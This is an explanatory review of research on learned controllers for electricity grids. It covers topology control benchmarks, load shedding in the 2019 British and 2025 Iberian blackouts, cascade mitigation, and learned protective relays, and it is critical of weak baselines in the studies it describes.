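RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which ran from 2019 to 2023. The basic measure is survival, the share of a scenario completed before the game ends. The later competition score was −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a controller that does nothing, 80 for finishing the scenario and 100 for finishing it with the lowest possible energy losses.

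The game ends as soon as any load or generator is disconnected, so cutting off one small town counts the same as a national blackout. None of the permitted actions sheds load. The elastic solver kept 60 MW of the invented city's 100 MW supplied after a double outage, but that would count as a failure here. Survival therefore cannot measure how much load a controller keeps supplied as the grid degrades, and the rules exclude load-shedding solvers, which would be the fairest comparison for the learned policies.

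Grid2Op includes a simple form of overload protection. Under the default settings that van der Sar and colleagues describe, a line trips if it stays above its rating for more than two steps, or immediately if it exceeds twice its rating. It then stays out for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes. These rules allow cascades to develop but do not represent relays with wrong settings. The simulator also handles voltage control and balances generation with demand, so a policy that does well in it has not been tested on anything like the Iberian blackout.

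### Outages that were absent from training

The most careful test of unfamiliar outages comes from de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*. They trained neural networks to imitate two rule-based experts on a grid of 14 substations. The greedy expert simulates every available action $a$ and chooses the one that gives the lowest loading on the busiest line:

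$$a_{\text{greedy}}=\arg\min_a\;\max_e\;\rho_e(a),$$

where $\rho_e$ is the flow on line $e$ divided by its rating. The N-1 expert also considers the loss of any further line $\ell$:

$$a_{N-1}=\arg\min_a\;\max_{\ell}\;\max_e\;\rho_e(a,\ell).$$

The training data covered the intact grid and the loss of six particular lines, one at a time. The researchers tested the networks on the loss of two other lines, again one at a time, so the test covered unfamiliar outages but not multiple ones.

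They compared a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every measurement, with two graph networks, which apply the same weights throughout the grid. In the usual graph, a generator exchanges information only with elements on its own busbar and, through the lines, with other substations. The network therefore has to decide whether to move the generator to the other busbar without direct information about what is already there. De Jong and colleagues added the missing links and gave them their own weights:

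$$h_u'=\sigma\Big(W_{\text{self}}h_u+W_{\text{same}}\!\!\sum_{v\in\text{same}}\!\!h_v+W_{\text{other}}\!\!\sum_{v\in\text{other}}\!\!h_v+W_{\text{line}}h_{\text{line}}+b\Big).$$

Here $h_u$ is the network's description of element $u$, and $h_u'$ is the updated description. The two sums run over the elements on the same busbar and those on the other busbar. The line term applies only to line ends, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

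| Controller | Matches expert, familiar outages | Matches expert, unfamiliar outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, unfamiliar outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Usual graph network | 73.0% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Graph network with both busbars | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Greedy expert | – | – | 81.8% | 86.3% |
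| N-1 expert | – | – | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| No action | – | – | 46.6% | 54.2% |

On unfamiliar outages, the fully connected network matched the expert's action less than half as often as on familiar ones, but it completed almost as many days. One reason is that several different actions can often relieve the same overload. The unfamiliar outages also happened to be easier, since even doing nothing completed more days. The fully connected network's completion rate was 4.5 percentage points above the greedy expert's on familiar outages but 2.6 points below it on unfamiliar ones. The graph network with both busbars saw its lead over the greedy expert fall from 6.0 points to 1.7, which is within the variation between runs.

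Each outage lasted four hours and happened twice a day, so the grid was intact for two-thirds of every completed day. A test with permanent outages would probably have shown a larger gap. When de Jong and colleagues trained the better graph network on the two test outages, it completed 92.7% of days, so unfamiliarity with the outages had lowered its completion rate by nearly five percentage points even in this mild test.

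Graph networks probably generalise better because they apply the same weights across the grid, and a missing line in one part resembles a missing line elsewhere. The extra busbar links helped mostly when some substations were already split, raising accuracy from 54.8% to 64.1%. With no substations split, both graph networks were right about 95% of the time.

The better graph network took about 4 milliseconds per decision, the greedy expert 0.7 seconds and the N-1 expert 4.7 seconds. All three fit easily into a five-minute step, so on this grid there is no reason to prefer the network alone to the N-1 expert.

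Combining the network with the N-1 expert worked better than using either alone. The network made the routine decisions, a simulation checked each one, and the expert took over whenever a line exceeded its rating. This hybrid completed 95.4% of days with unfamiliar outages, compared with 93.1% for the N-1 expert alone. The gain is small and doesn't come from speed. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network may have benefited from training data that left out the days on which the experts failed.

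### When a greedy rule is enough

Greedy rules also did well in the competitions. The second-placed entry in 2021 simulated 208 actions and chose the one with the lowest maximum line loading. In 2022, the second- and third-placed entries used search and optimisation without a learned policy. The second-placed team that year had tried reinforcement learning but couldn't get better results with it.

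Van der Sar and colleagues later compared the approaches on a 14-substation grid. They trained separate policies for each column of survival results, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in this field. The second column gives results with an opponent that repeatedly disconnected lines.

| Controller | Share of month survived, no attacks | Share of month survived, line attacks | Time per decision |
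|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 20.9% | 1.9% | under 0.1 ms |
| PPO, basic version | 87.3% | 5.7% | 2 ms |
| PPO, best settings combined | 96.9% | 8.6% | 3–4 ms |
| Greedy rule, 133 actions | 100% | 9.0% | about 370 ms |
| Greedy rule, 9 actions | 52.1% | 9.9% | about 31 ms |

No controller completed a month under attack, and the greedy rule's 9% is about two and a half days. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because losing certain lines makes this grid almost impossible to operate. Without an estimate of the best achievable result, we can't tell how much of the drop better controllers could have avoided.

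The nine-action version was limited to actions that favour robust grid layouts. It did badly in calm conditions but slightly better than the version with the full list of actions under attack. The set of actions a controller considers can therefore matter more than how well it chooses among them.

Speed becomes important on larger grids. The greedy rule needed about 2.8 milliseconds per action, so trying all of the roughly 73,000 substation actions on a 118-substation grid would take at least 3.4 minutes on one processor, most of the five-minute step. Looking two steps ahead by trying every pair of actions would take about 49 seconds on the small grid but nearly six months on the large one.

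A greedy rule also rejects an action that brings no immediate benefit, even if it is the first move of a good plan. The 2022 winner, which used a learned model to guide a search through sequences of actions, beat the greedy entries. Another policy in the survey stores whole grid layouts that proved safe after a contingency, then moves towards one of them over several steps. On the 118-substation grid, its average survival was 1,436 steps, compared with 1,160 for the same team's earlier policy. These results are the better arguments for learning, although both methods still use a conventional simulator to test their actions.

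### Up to five lines out at once

In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested an agent for a 14-substation grid under multiple outages. The agent has two policies. A general policy acts while all lines are below a loading threshold, and a critical policy takes over when any line exceeds it. They raised demand by 25%, removed sets of one to five lines, and let an opponent attack heavily loaded lines at every step.

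| Initial outages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival score with the agent | 95.10 | 98.97 | 99.05 | 99.13 | 99.11 |
| Survival score with no agent | 70.20 | 37.45 | 15.28 | 4.56 | 0.93 |

Peter and Korkali report very high scores for their agent, but they compare it only with a baseline that takes no action. The comparison therefore can't show whether the agent's training mattered or whether any sensible rule would have worked. In experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, adding a rule that reconnected lines whenever this helped doubled one policy's survival under attack, from 2.4% to 4.8% of the month. Peter and Korkali tested neither this rule nor a greedy one, and they do not state whether the outage sets were excluded from training.

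It is also odd that the agent scored higher with five lines out than with one. The standard version of this grid has 20 lines, and losing one of them is enough to cut off part of the network, which normally ends the game. That line belongs to a quarter of all possible five-line sets:

$$\frac{\binom{19}{4}}{\binom{20}{5}}=\frac{5}{20}=\frac14.$$

A score of 99 is hard to explain if the screening covered every set and the usual rule applied. Perhaps the agent could reconnect lines before the game ended, or the screening handled these sets differently. An operator could not reconnect lines whose towers had been brought down by a storm.

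### Larger grids and continuous control

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built on Grid2Op with grid operators from several countries. It standardises the tasks, available actions and rewards so that researchers can compare algorithms fairly. The table shows the average share of a month that PPO survived. The fixed rules are the better of two options: staying idle when no line is close to its limit, or also restoring the normal grid layout.

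| Grid and disturbances | Switching, PPO alone | Switching, PPO with fixed rules | Redispatch and curtailment, PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 17% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line losses | 6% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| 118 substations with batteries, maintenance and random line losses | 4% | 28% | 25% |

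The switching policies did well on the smallest grid but not on the larger ones, even though they chose from a shortened list of actions on every grid (the 50 best-ranked on the smallest). Policies that adjusted generators and curtailed renewable output did no better, although they had far fewer variables to control. The fixed rules helped every algorithm on most grids. On the smallest, they raised the survival of DQN, another common method, from 7% to 86%.

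These figures are probably well below what the best learned policies can achieve. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms rather than the specialised designs that won the competitions, and they limited computing time to 48 hours. They report no results for a greedy rule or an optimiser on the same tasks, so the low survival rates don't show that a conventional controller would have done better.

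Making safety an explicit part of training did not solve the problem. The researchers tried a version of PPO that maximises

$$J_R-\sum_i\lambda_i\,(V_{C_i}-\tau_i),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $V_{C_i}$ the expected cost of breaking constraint $i$, $\tau_i$ the allowed amount and $\lambda_i$ a penalty weight that training adjusts. Even on the smallest grid, this version survived for less time than ordinary PPO and overloaded lines more severely. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made it harder to learn any effective policy at all.

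Random line losses are a weak test of security. The benchmark's developers recommend that future versions check every possible single outage or use an opponent that searches for each policy's weaknesses. Such an opponent would be even more useful for combinations of outages, which quickly become too numerous to check exhaustively.

### Restoring supply after damage

Restoration in local distribution grids is a better setting for measuring graceful degradation because a controller can restore power to some customers but not others. The result can therefore be measured as an amount of power or energy rather than only as survival or failure.

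In *Dual-Head Physics-Informed Graph Decision Transformer for Distribution System Restoration*, Zhao, Wei-Kocsis and colleagues (2025) trained a model to close switches one after another until local generators and the substation had restored supply. The model predicts the next switching action from the sequence of earlier states and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. It first predicts intermediate goals, such as restoring a third of the grid, then chooses switches to reach them. A fixed filter removes actions that would form a loop or energise the same section twice.

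On a 240-node grid, Zhao and colleagues trained their model with constant demand and tested it with changing demand. It restored the full 1,566 kW in all 50 trials. PPO restored almost the same amount on average, but 31 of its 50 solutions broke the limits on how quickly generators can change output. Zhao and colleagues' model produced identical results in every trial, so its 50 trials are closer to a single success than to 50 independent ones.

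The next tests introduced two switch failures that were absent from training. One isolated the main substation and the other a local generator. In each case, the model still restored 1,566 kW, and its total reward fell by about 2% to 4%.

This is good evidence that the model can find a new switching sequence. However, each scenario cut off only one source, and the remaining sources could evidently still supply all the demand, so the model never had to choose which customers to leave without power. Zhao and colleagues also report no other method's results for either scenario, and a solver given the updated network might have found the same answer.

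*Outage Detection in Self-Healing Smart Grids Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and Wang, 2026) includes concurrent line outages in its tests. Despite the title, its policy restores supply by operating switches and shedding load. The reward, which resembles an elastic formulation, is the energy supplied minus a penalty for voltage violations, or zero if the power flow fails to converge.

On a 123-bus grid, the policy supplied 1,912 kWh, compared with 983 kWh for an earlier learned model. It also roughly halved the voltage violations, but still did not meet every voltage limit. On a 13-bus grid, the two models gave identical results.

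The researchers chose the test outages by hand, including single and concurrent ones, but did not report results separately for each number of outages. Training used a random outage generator, and they do not state that it excluded the test combinations. They also name a mixed-integer optimiser as a baseline, which would have been close to a fair comparison, but their results compare only the two learned models. The policy produced its decisions within milliseconds. Without knowing how long the optimiser took and how much energy it supplied, we can't tell whether that speed was useful or how much supply was lost in exchange for it.

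## Do learned load-shedding controllers do better than fixed schemes in an emergency?

There is little evidence so far that learned load-shedding controllers do better than fixed schemes in an emergency. Fixed schemes cope with many faults that nobody listed in advance, because they respond to a measured symptom, such as low frequency, whatever caused it. They can fail badly in kinds of emergency their designers did not anticipate, as in Spain and Portugal in 2025. A learned controller that uses more measurements might do better in such emergencies. The recent studies described below did not test this or compare their controllers with a fixed scheme.

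### How the fixed schemes work

When a power station trips, the machines still running cover the shortage for the first few seconds out of their own rotational energy, so they slow down. Frequency falls at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{df}{dt}\approx-\frac{f_0}{2E}\,D,$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency, $D$ the shortage in megawatts and $E$ the energy stored in the rotating machines, in megawatt-seconds. Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, so a relay in any substation can detect a national shortage without a communication link.

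Staged under-frequency shedding disconnects a block of customers at each stage, once frequency has stayed below that stage's threshold for a set time. Great Britain's scheme has nine stages, according to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a report from a joint committee of government, regulator and industry. The first stage acts at 48.8 Hz and should disconnect about 5% of demand. All nine can disconnect up to 60%.

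An invented island grid shows why this works for unlisted faults. Demand is 10,000 MW and the machines store 50,000 megawatt-seconds. There are ten stages of 500 MW each, spaced 0.2 Hz apart, and each takes 0.2 seconds to act. Suppose several power stations fail and leave a shortage of 1,200 MW after all reserves have responded. Frequency falls at 0.6 Hz per second, and the relays disconnect three blocks, or 1,500 MW, before it recovers. If demand doesn't itself change with frequency, the amount shed for blocks of size $B$ is

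$$B\left\lceil \frac{D}{B}\right\rceil,$$

which exceeds the shortage by less than one block. It doesn't matter which power stations failed, or how many. This is graceful degradation in a fairly strict sense, and it requires no list of faults.

The fixed scheme may shed too much load when the shortage exceeds 2,000 MW, because frequency then falls by more than 0.2 Hz in 0.2 seconds and the second relay operates before the first block is off. Above 5,000 MW, the blocks run out and the grid collapses. The scheme also disconnects the same feeders (the local lines that supply customers) in the same order every time, even if other customers would be a better choice that day.

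Under-voltage shedding works in a similar way but locally. For example, a relay might disconnect 5% of a city's load if voltage stays below 90% of nominal for five seconds, then another 5% if it is still low three seconds later. Some delay is essential because every nearby short circuit pulls voltage down until circuit breakers clear it, and motors that have slowed then draw a heavy current as they recover. A relay with no delay would disconnect customers during faults that were about to clear. If the delay is too long, the voltage may collapse before the relay acts.

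A remedial action scheme works from a table of preset actions, such as cutting a power station's output by 300 MW if lines A and B both open. Because engineers study each listed outage in advance, the action can be fast and well chosen. But if lines A and C open and the table has no entry for that pair, the scheme does nothing. Some schemes avoid part of this problem by acting on a measured overload. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US research institute, gives the example of a scheme that automatically reduces a generator's output or trips it when a line overloads.

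### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, the British operator was holding about 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss. At 16:52, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. The line's protection cleared the fault correctly, but the disturbance also reduced generation elsewhere. A fault in the Hornsea offshore wind farm's voltage control cut its output from 799 MW to 62 MW. A steam turbine tripped at the Little Barford gas power station. Protection on small local generators disconnected roughly another 500 to 580 MW.

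The grid lost at least 2,000 MW in total, about twice the reserve. The reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, and frequency was recovering when a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped. Frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz and triggered the first shedding stage, which disconnected more than a million customers, about 900 MW of demand. Frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the lightning strike, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

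The relays that shed load on 9 August 2019 only had to measure 48.8 Hz, so they worked without being programmed for a lightning strike combined with a wind farm control fault and a turbine trip. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, suggests that the shedding arguably saved the system from complete collapse. National Grid ESO (2020), the operator, reports that it had already used all its normal backup, including 472 MW of batteries.

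The scheme disconnected 4.0% of demand instead of the intended 5%. According to simulations, about 550 MW of local generation also disconnected at this point, most likely because it was on the same feeders as the disconnected customers. On those figures, shedding 900 MW of demand reduced the shortage by only about 350 MW. EPRI reports that shedding schemes in several parts of the world have increasingly under-delivered over the past five years, and names local generation as one possible cause.

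The relays also disconnected two hospitals and Newcastle airport, because the rules did not require distribution companies to protect essential services. Backup generators kept the hospitals running.

A controller with live data from each feeder, perhaps a learned one, could make better choices. But a simple rule that skips any feeder exporting power would solve much of the local generation problem. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel on the Iberian blackout recommended this kind of blocking.

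Holding more reserve would be another solution, but it would be expensive. Frequency response and reserve cost more than £270 million in 2018/19, and E3C counted only one earlier event of this kind in 25 years.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian emergency also involved a shortage of generation, but it arose because generators disconnected when voltage was too high. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so their disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that went beyond the N-1 criterion.

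Automatic load shedding acted between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, according to pv magazine. It disconnected pumps as well as customers on local distribution grids, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026). The expert panel found that the schemes had worked as designed, but by 12:33:24 the grid had lost its last connection to France and collapsed.

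The panel found that the shedding could not stop an overvoltage collapse, which leaves open whether it made matters worse. The diagram of causes in ENTSO-E's briefing includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by customers and generators, but does not show how much of this came from shedding. In *Iberian blackout* (2026), Bialek, a power systems researcher at Imperial College London, argues that shedding removed reactive consumption and reduced the flow on the lines, which raised voltage and tripped more generators.

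EPRI makes the same argument about overvoltage in general but does not apply it to this event. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for its review, but the physics is not in dispute. The shedding therefore probably raised voltage further. It probably did not change the outcome, because Spain and Portugal were already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe when the shedding began.

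### When the right response to one symptom worsens another

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The net amount it produces is approximately

$$Q\approx bV^2-3XI^2,$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, $X$ the line's reactance and $b$ a measure of its capacitance. The first term barely changes with load, while the second grows with the square of the current.

A hypothetical 400-kilovolt line produces 90 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power and has a reactance of 45 ohms. At 1,000 amperes it absorbs 135 Mvar, so it draws a net 45 Mvar from the grid and lowers the voltage. If load shedding halves the current, the line absorbs only 34 Mvar and supplies a net 56 Mvar to the grid. The disconnected customers' motors also stop absorbing reactive power, and both effects raise the voltage.

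| Emergency | Effect of shedding on frequency | Effect of shedding on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Too little generation, normal voltage | Raises it, which helps | Raises it, usually harmlessly |
| Voltage sagging on heavily loaded lines | Raises it slightly | Raises it, which helps |
| Generators tripping on high voltage | Raises it, which helps | Raises it, which can trip more generators |

In Iberia, the relays correctly detected low frequency, and there was too little generation. But disconnecting more customers raised the voltage, which could trip more generators and lower the frequency again. A relay that measures only frequency cannot distinguish this case from the British one.

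Earlier on the day of the Iberian blackout, power was oscillating between parts of the European grid, and operators followed the protocol that French and Spanish operators had agreed for such cases. They reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines and reduced exports to France. These steps damped the oscillations, but they also reduced the load on each line and raised the voltage, though the voltage stayed within the operating range. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that operators should check established procedures for unintended effects as the grid changes.

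The missing response was probably another fixed rule, one that switches shunt reactors automatically. At 12:32, about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still out of service, awaiting manual switching. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. France switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse.

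A learned policy that measured both voltage and frequency might learn to switch in reactors before disconnecting customers, but only if its training simulations included generators that trip on high voltage, some of them earlier than the rules allow. Developers had little reason to simulate this before the Iberian blackout of April 2025. ENTSO-E describes that event as the first in continental Europe in which a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage contributed to a blackout.

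### Learned control of cascading outages

*Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2020, and a 2022 successor added meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new conditions. Another 2022 method chose how much load to shed during a cascade using only three facts about the grid: how many lines had failed, the largest capacity among those lines, and whether the cascade had ended.

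*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that uses more information and disconnects lines instead of shedding load. The policy receives the status and relative loading of every line. After each round of outages, it can disconnect one more line or do nothing. Disconnecting a line can help by redirecting power onto paths with spare capacity.

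In their simulator, a line at or above 150% of its rating always trips. Below that, an overloaded line is more likely to trip the greater the overload. For example, a line at 120% trips 40% of the time. The researchers first trained the policy to do nothing, then improved it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm also used in many of the grid-operation tests. The cascades started with two, three or four lines out on a 118-bus grid.

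Over 1,000 simulated cascades on that grid, the policy clearly reduced the number of rounds and line outages compared with doing nothing. The amount of load shed fell only slightly. The reward explains why. Apart from a small charge for acting and a large one if the power flow fails, the cost of a round that continues the cascade is

$$1+100\left(1-e^{-0.01N}\right)+\frac{L_{t-1}-L_t}{L_{t-1}},$$

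where $N$ is the number of new line outages and $L_t$ the load still connected. One line outage costs about 1, while disconnecting half of all customers costs only 0.5. The policy learned to save lines because the reward valued lines more than customers.

Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, because a conventional program would have time to simulate every possible line opening. Zhou and colleagues assume 10 to 20 minutes between rounds, based on records of real cascades. The standard 118-bus grid has 186 lines and transformers, so at 20 milliseconds per simulation the program would finish in less than four seconds. The policy's speed would matter in a cascade as fast as the Iberian one, but a simulator that trips only overloaded lines cannot represent that cascade.

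The policy opened a few lines much more often than others, so a preset table covering those lines might achieve much of the same benefit, though the researchers did not test one.

### Learned control of generator swings

After a short circuit, generators can swing against each other and lose synchronism within seconds. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to prevent this by charging and discharging a battery or similar storage next to each generator. These controllers do not shed load, but like load-shedding controllers, they must act within seconds.

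The test grid has 39 buses and ten generators. Each generator has its own small neural network with five inputs: the generator's frequency, rotor angle and previous command, and the frequencies of the two generators most strongly connected to it. The networks first learned to imitate a conventional local controller, then trained with PPO using a reward for quick stabilisation. In the federated part of the training, the program periodically averaged the ten networks' weights, then let each network readjust to its own generator.

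Each test began with a short circuit at a bus, followed 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 seconds later by the loss of the faulted line. Training used faults at five places, and testing used those five and three more. Testing all three delays at each of the eight places made 24 trials.

| Controller | Information used | Trials stabilised | Average time, training faults | Average time, unseen faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
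| Conventional, central | Whole grid | 24 of 24 | 44.6 s | 41.0 s |
| Conventional, local | Own generator | 0 of 24 | – | – |
| Learned, local | Own generator and two neighbours' frequencies | 24 of 24 | 13.4 s | 9.5 s |

Although the learned controllers exchange little information, they worked about 3.6 times faster overall than the central one and used much less power. All ten networks together took 0.56 milliseconds to compute their commands.

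The result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar emergencies. Every fault involved the loss of a single line, and the unseen faults differed from the training faults only in location. The unseen faults were tested in only nine trials. Even if those trials were independent, nine successes out of nine would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 28%, at the 95% confidence level. The standard for success was also fairly low, since every generator had to stay within 1% of nominal frequency for only 0.2 seconds.

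The controllers also relied on a program that reselected each generator's two neighbours for every fault, using the network as it stood after the line had tripped. In a real emergency, something would first have to identify which lines were out, a separate problem that learned fault detection also tries to solve. If several lines tripped and the program missed one, it might select the wrong neighbours.

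The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning, because the learned controller received information from its neighbours and the conventional local controller did not. A fairer comparison would use a conventional controller that also had the two neighbouring frequencies. The researchers plan to test which parts of their method produced the improvement.

In two earlier studies, Al-Refai and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the central controller. The networks reproduced its commands with low error but did not reliably keep the grid stable under unseen faults. In the first study, fully local networks could stabilise the grid only when most of the control power was at generators with high inertia. The group therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards stability directly rather than similarity to the central controller's commands.

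### When a gradual response helps

People often describe learned policies as softer than fixed rules, because they can adjust an action in proportion to the problem. This helps when the controller has incomplete information and can act repeatedly. Suppose it removes a fraction $k$ of the remaining shortage with each action. After $n$ actions, a shortage that began at $D_0$ has shrunk to

$$D_n=(1-k)^nD_0.$$

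If the shortage is 1,300 MW but the grid model's estimate is 1,000 MW, a single preset cut of 1,000 MW leaves 300 MW uncovered. A controller that halves the measured shortage with each action leaves 41 MW after five actions, without needing an advance estimate of the total.

The same controller can fail when it must cut a minimum amount of load before a deadline. Suppose the shortage really is 1,000 MW, the grid will collapse unless the shortage falls below 100 MW within 0.7 seconds, and each action takes 0.2 seconds. The controller has time for three actions, which leave a shortage of 125 MW, so the grid collapses, whereas the crude preset cut would have saved it. The invented city with three lines lost power for the same reason when the learned policy had time for only one action.

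Storage is well suited to gradual control. The controllers in the 39-bus study could change their commands every hundredth of a second and reverse a mistake immediately. Disconnected customers may wait much longer to be reconnected, so a load-shedding policy that overreacts does more harm.

Staged shedding is a coarse form of gradual control. It cuts one block of load, and cuts another only if frequency keeps falling. A fixed staged scheme therefore already has any advantage that a learned policy gains just from acting repeatedly, so an experiment has to compare the two to show whether learning adds anything.

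### Testing on another kind of failure

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Al-Refai and colleagues trained a controller on one kind of failure and tested it on another. The cascade policy was trained and tested on overloaded lines, and the study does not report excluding any type of outage from training. The storage controllers were always trained and tested on a short circuit followed by a line trip. Their simulator models the generators' frequency and angles but not overvoltage trips, so it could not reproduce the Iberian cascade either.

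Researchers could train a load-shedding policy on generation shortages at normal voltage, then test it on generators tripping on high voltage. Shedding load would have earned a reward in nearly every training emergency, and nothing in training would have taught the policy to avoid it when voltage was high. The policy would probably disconnect customers, as the fixed relays did, even if voltage were among its inputs.

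## When does a learned protective relay help, and when does it hurt?

A learned relay can help where fault currents are too weak or variable for a fixed threshold. It can do harm when it mistakes a harmless disturbance for a fault and disconnects healthy equipment, possibly when the grid has little spare capacity. In simulations, learned relays often detect faults very well, but there is much less evidence that they avoid tripping when there is no fault.

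The relays in this section each isolate one faulty component, usually a short-circuited line. They have less time to act than load-shedding relays, which respond to a power shortage across a whole grid. PJM (2025), which runs part of the eastern United States grid, teaches its operators that primary relays generally act within one cycle of the alternating current, about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz.

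### How conventional relays decide

An overcurrent relay trips when the current exceeds a set value, called the pickup. Most versions wait longer when the excess is small. On a standard curve that engineers call "very inverse", the delay in seconds is

$$t=T\left(\frac{19.61}{M^2-1}+0.491\right),$$

where $M$ is the current divided by the pickup value and $T$ is an adjustable setting. With $T=0.2$, the relay trips after 0.26 seconds at five times the pickup value and after 3.2 seconds at 1.5 times. Below the pickup it never trips. Engineers give relays closer to the substation longer delays, so that the relay nearest the fault acts first and disconnects as few customers as possible.

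A distance relay divides the voltage at its location by the current. During a short circuit, the result is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault. On a line with an impedance of 20 ohms, the relay might trip at once below 16 ohms and after a short delay below 24 ohms. The delayed zone covers the far end of the line and backs up the relays on the next one.

A differential relay compares the current entering a component with the current leaving it. The two are nearly equal unless a fault inside the component diverts some of the current. On a line, the comparison requires a communication link between the two ends, which many local distribution grids lack.

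NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) divides reliability into dependability, the certainty that a relay trips when a fault requires it, and security, the certainty that it does not trip otherwise. A more sensitive setting usually improves dependability but reduces security. NERC also advises engineers to base settings on a range of credible operating conditions and to design protection that still works after at least one of its own components fails. Several faults at once can fall outside both the conditions used to choose the settings and the component failures the design can tolerate.

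### Why fixed settings are under strain

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, which limit their current to protect their own electronics. In *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid*, Slane and Mate (2026) note that a conventional generator's current often rises to at least five times its rated value in a short circuit, while an inverter's may only double. An overcurrent relay may miss the fault because the rise is so small. For the first few milliseconds, before its controls react, an inverter can also produce a spike of about five times its rated current. On a grid with many inverters, these spikes could make some relays trip too early.

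Local generation and resistance at the fault add to the problem. Wu, Kalathil and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Protection in DER-Rich Distribution Grids*, calculated what a substation relay would measure on a simple feeder with a generator partway along it. With the generator off, the fault current at the relay was 3.84 times the normal load current when the fault had almost no resistance, and 1.28 times when it had 5 ohms. With 5 ohms of resistance and a generator that could supply 75% of the load, it fell to 0.70 times. Overcurrent relays usually need at least two to three times the maximum load current to detect faults reliably, and no threshold can pick out a fault whose current is below the normal load.

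Multiple outages can cause a distance relay to trip a healthy line. If the line carries apparent power $S$ at voltage $V$, the relay measures an impedance of about $V^2/S$. For a hypothetical 400-kilovolt line carrying 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA), that is 200 ohms. If neighbouring lines trip, the line might carry 2,000 MVA at 340 kilovolts, and the measured impedance would drop to 58 ohms. A backup zone that reaches 60 ohms would then trip the line, unless the relay also uses the angle between voltage and current to distinguish heavy load from a fault. If two short circuits occur at once, the second changes the voltage and current at the relay, so their ratio may no longer give the distance to either fault.

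Differential relays cope best when the fault current is small or the direction of flow is unknown, so they are the fair baseline for a learned relay where a communication link exists. On feeders without a link, the fair baseline is usually a well-set overcurrent relay.

### Where learning has helped

Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train relays for feeders of this kind. Each relay receives only the recent currents at its own location, its breaker's status and the value of a countdown timer. When it detects a fault, it starts the timer, and it can cancel the countdown if another relay clears the fault first. The researchers trained the relay farthest from the substation, froze its policy, then trained the next one up the feeder to act as its backup.

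One study tested a single substation relay on a 34-node feeder where solar panels supplied up to 30% of the load. In 5,000 simulated faults, the learned relay missed 0.32%, compared with 15.46% for an overcurrent relay. Neither tripped in 5,000 runs without a fault. With peak solar capacity 30% beyond the training range, the learned relay's failure rate rose to 0.88% and the overcurrent relay's to 22.9%.

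The learned relay degrades gracefully over a modest range, on a problem that suits learning well. However, the overcurrent relay was still set for a feeder without solar panels, on which it missed only 0.42% of faults. An engineer would normally have recalculated the settings, although fault and load currents overlap, which limits how much recalculation could help. The fault-free runs varied load and solar output, which is a much easier test of security than switching on a large transformer.

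### A trip is all or nothing

A dispatch model that sets a generator 1% too high usually does little harm, but a relay has no such margin because a breaker is either open or closed. Suppose a neural network gives two neighbouring lines fault scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and the fault is on the second. The network is almost right by most measures of error, but it opens a healthy line and leaves the short circuit in place. Many breakers close again automatically after a pause, which helps if the fault was brief, but by then the current has moved to other lines and other relays may have tripped.

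In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection*, Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues (2026) measured how much a first wrong trip matters. They trained a neural network on recordings from a simulated medium-voltage grid with 14 buses and 15 line segments. At each of 9,600 time steps per second, the network either waits or trips one of the 15 lines. "Offline" means the network learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out its own trips on the grid.

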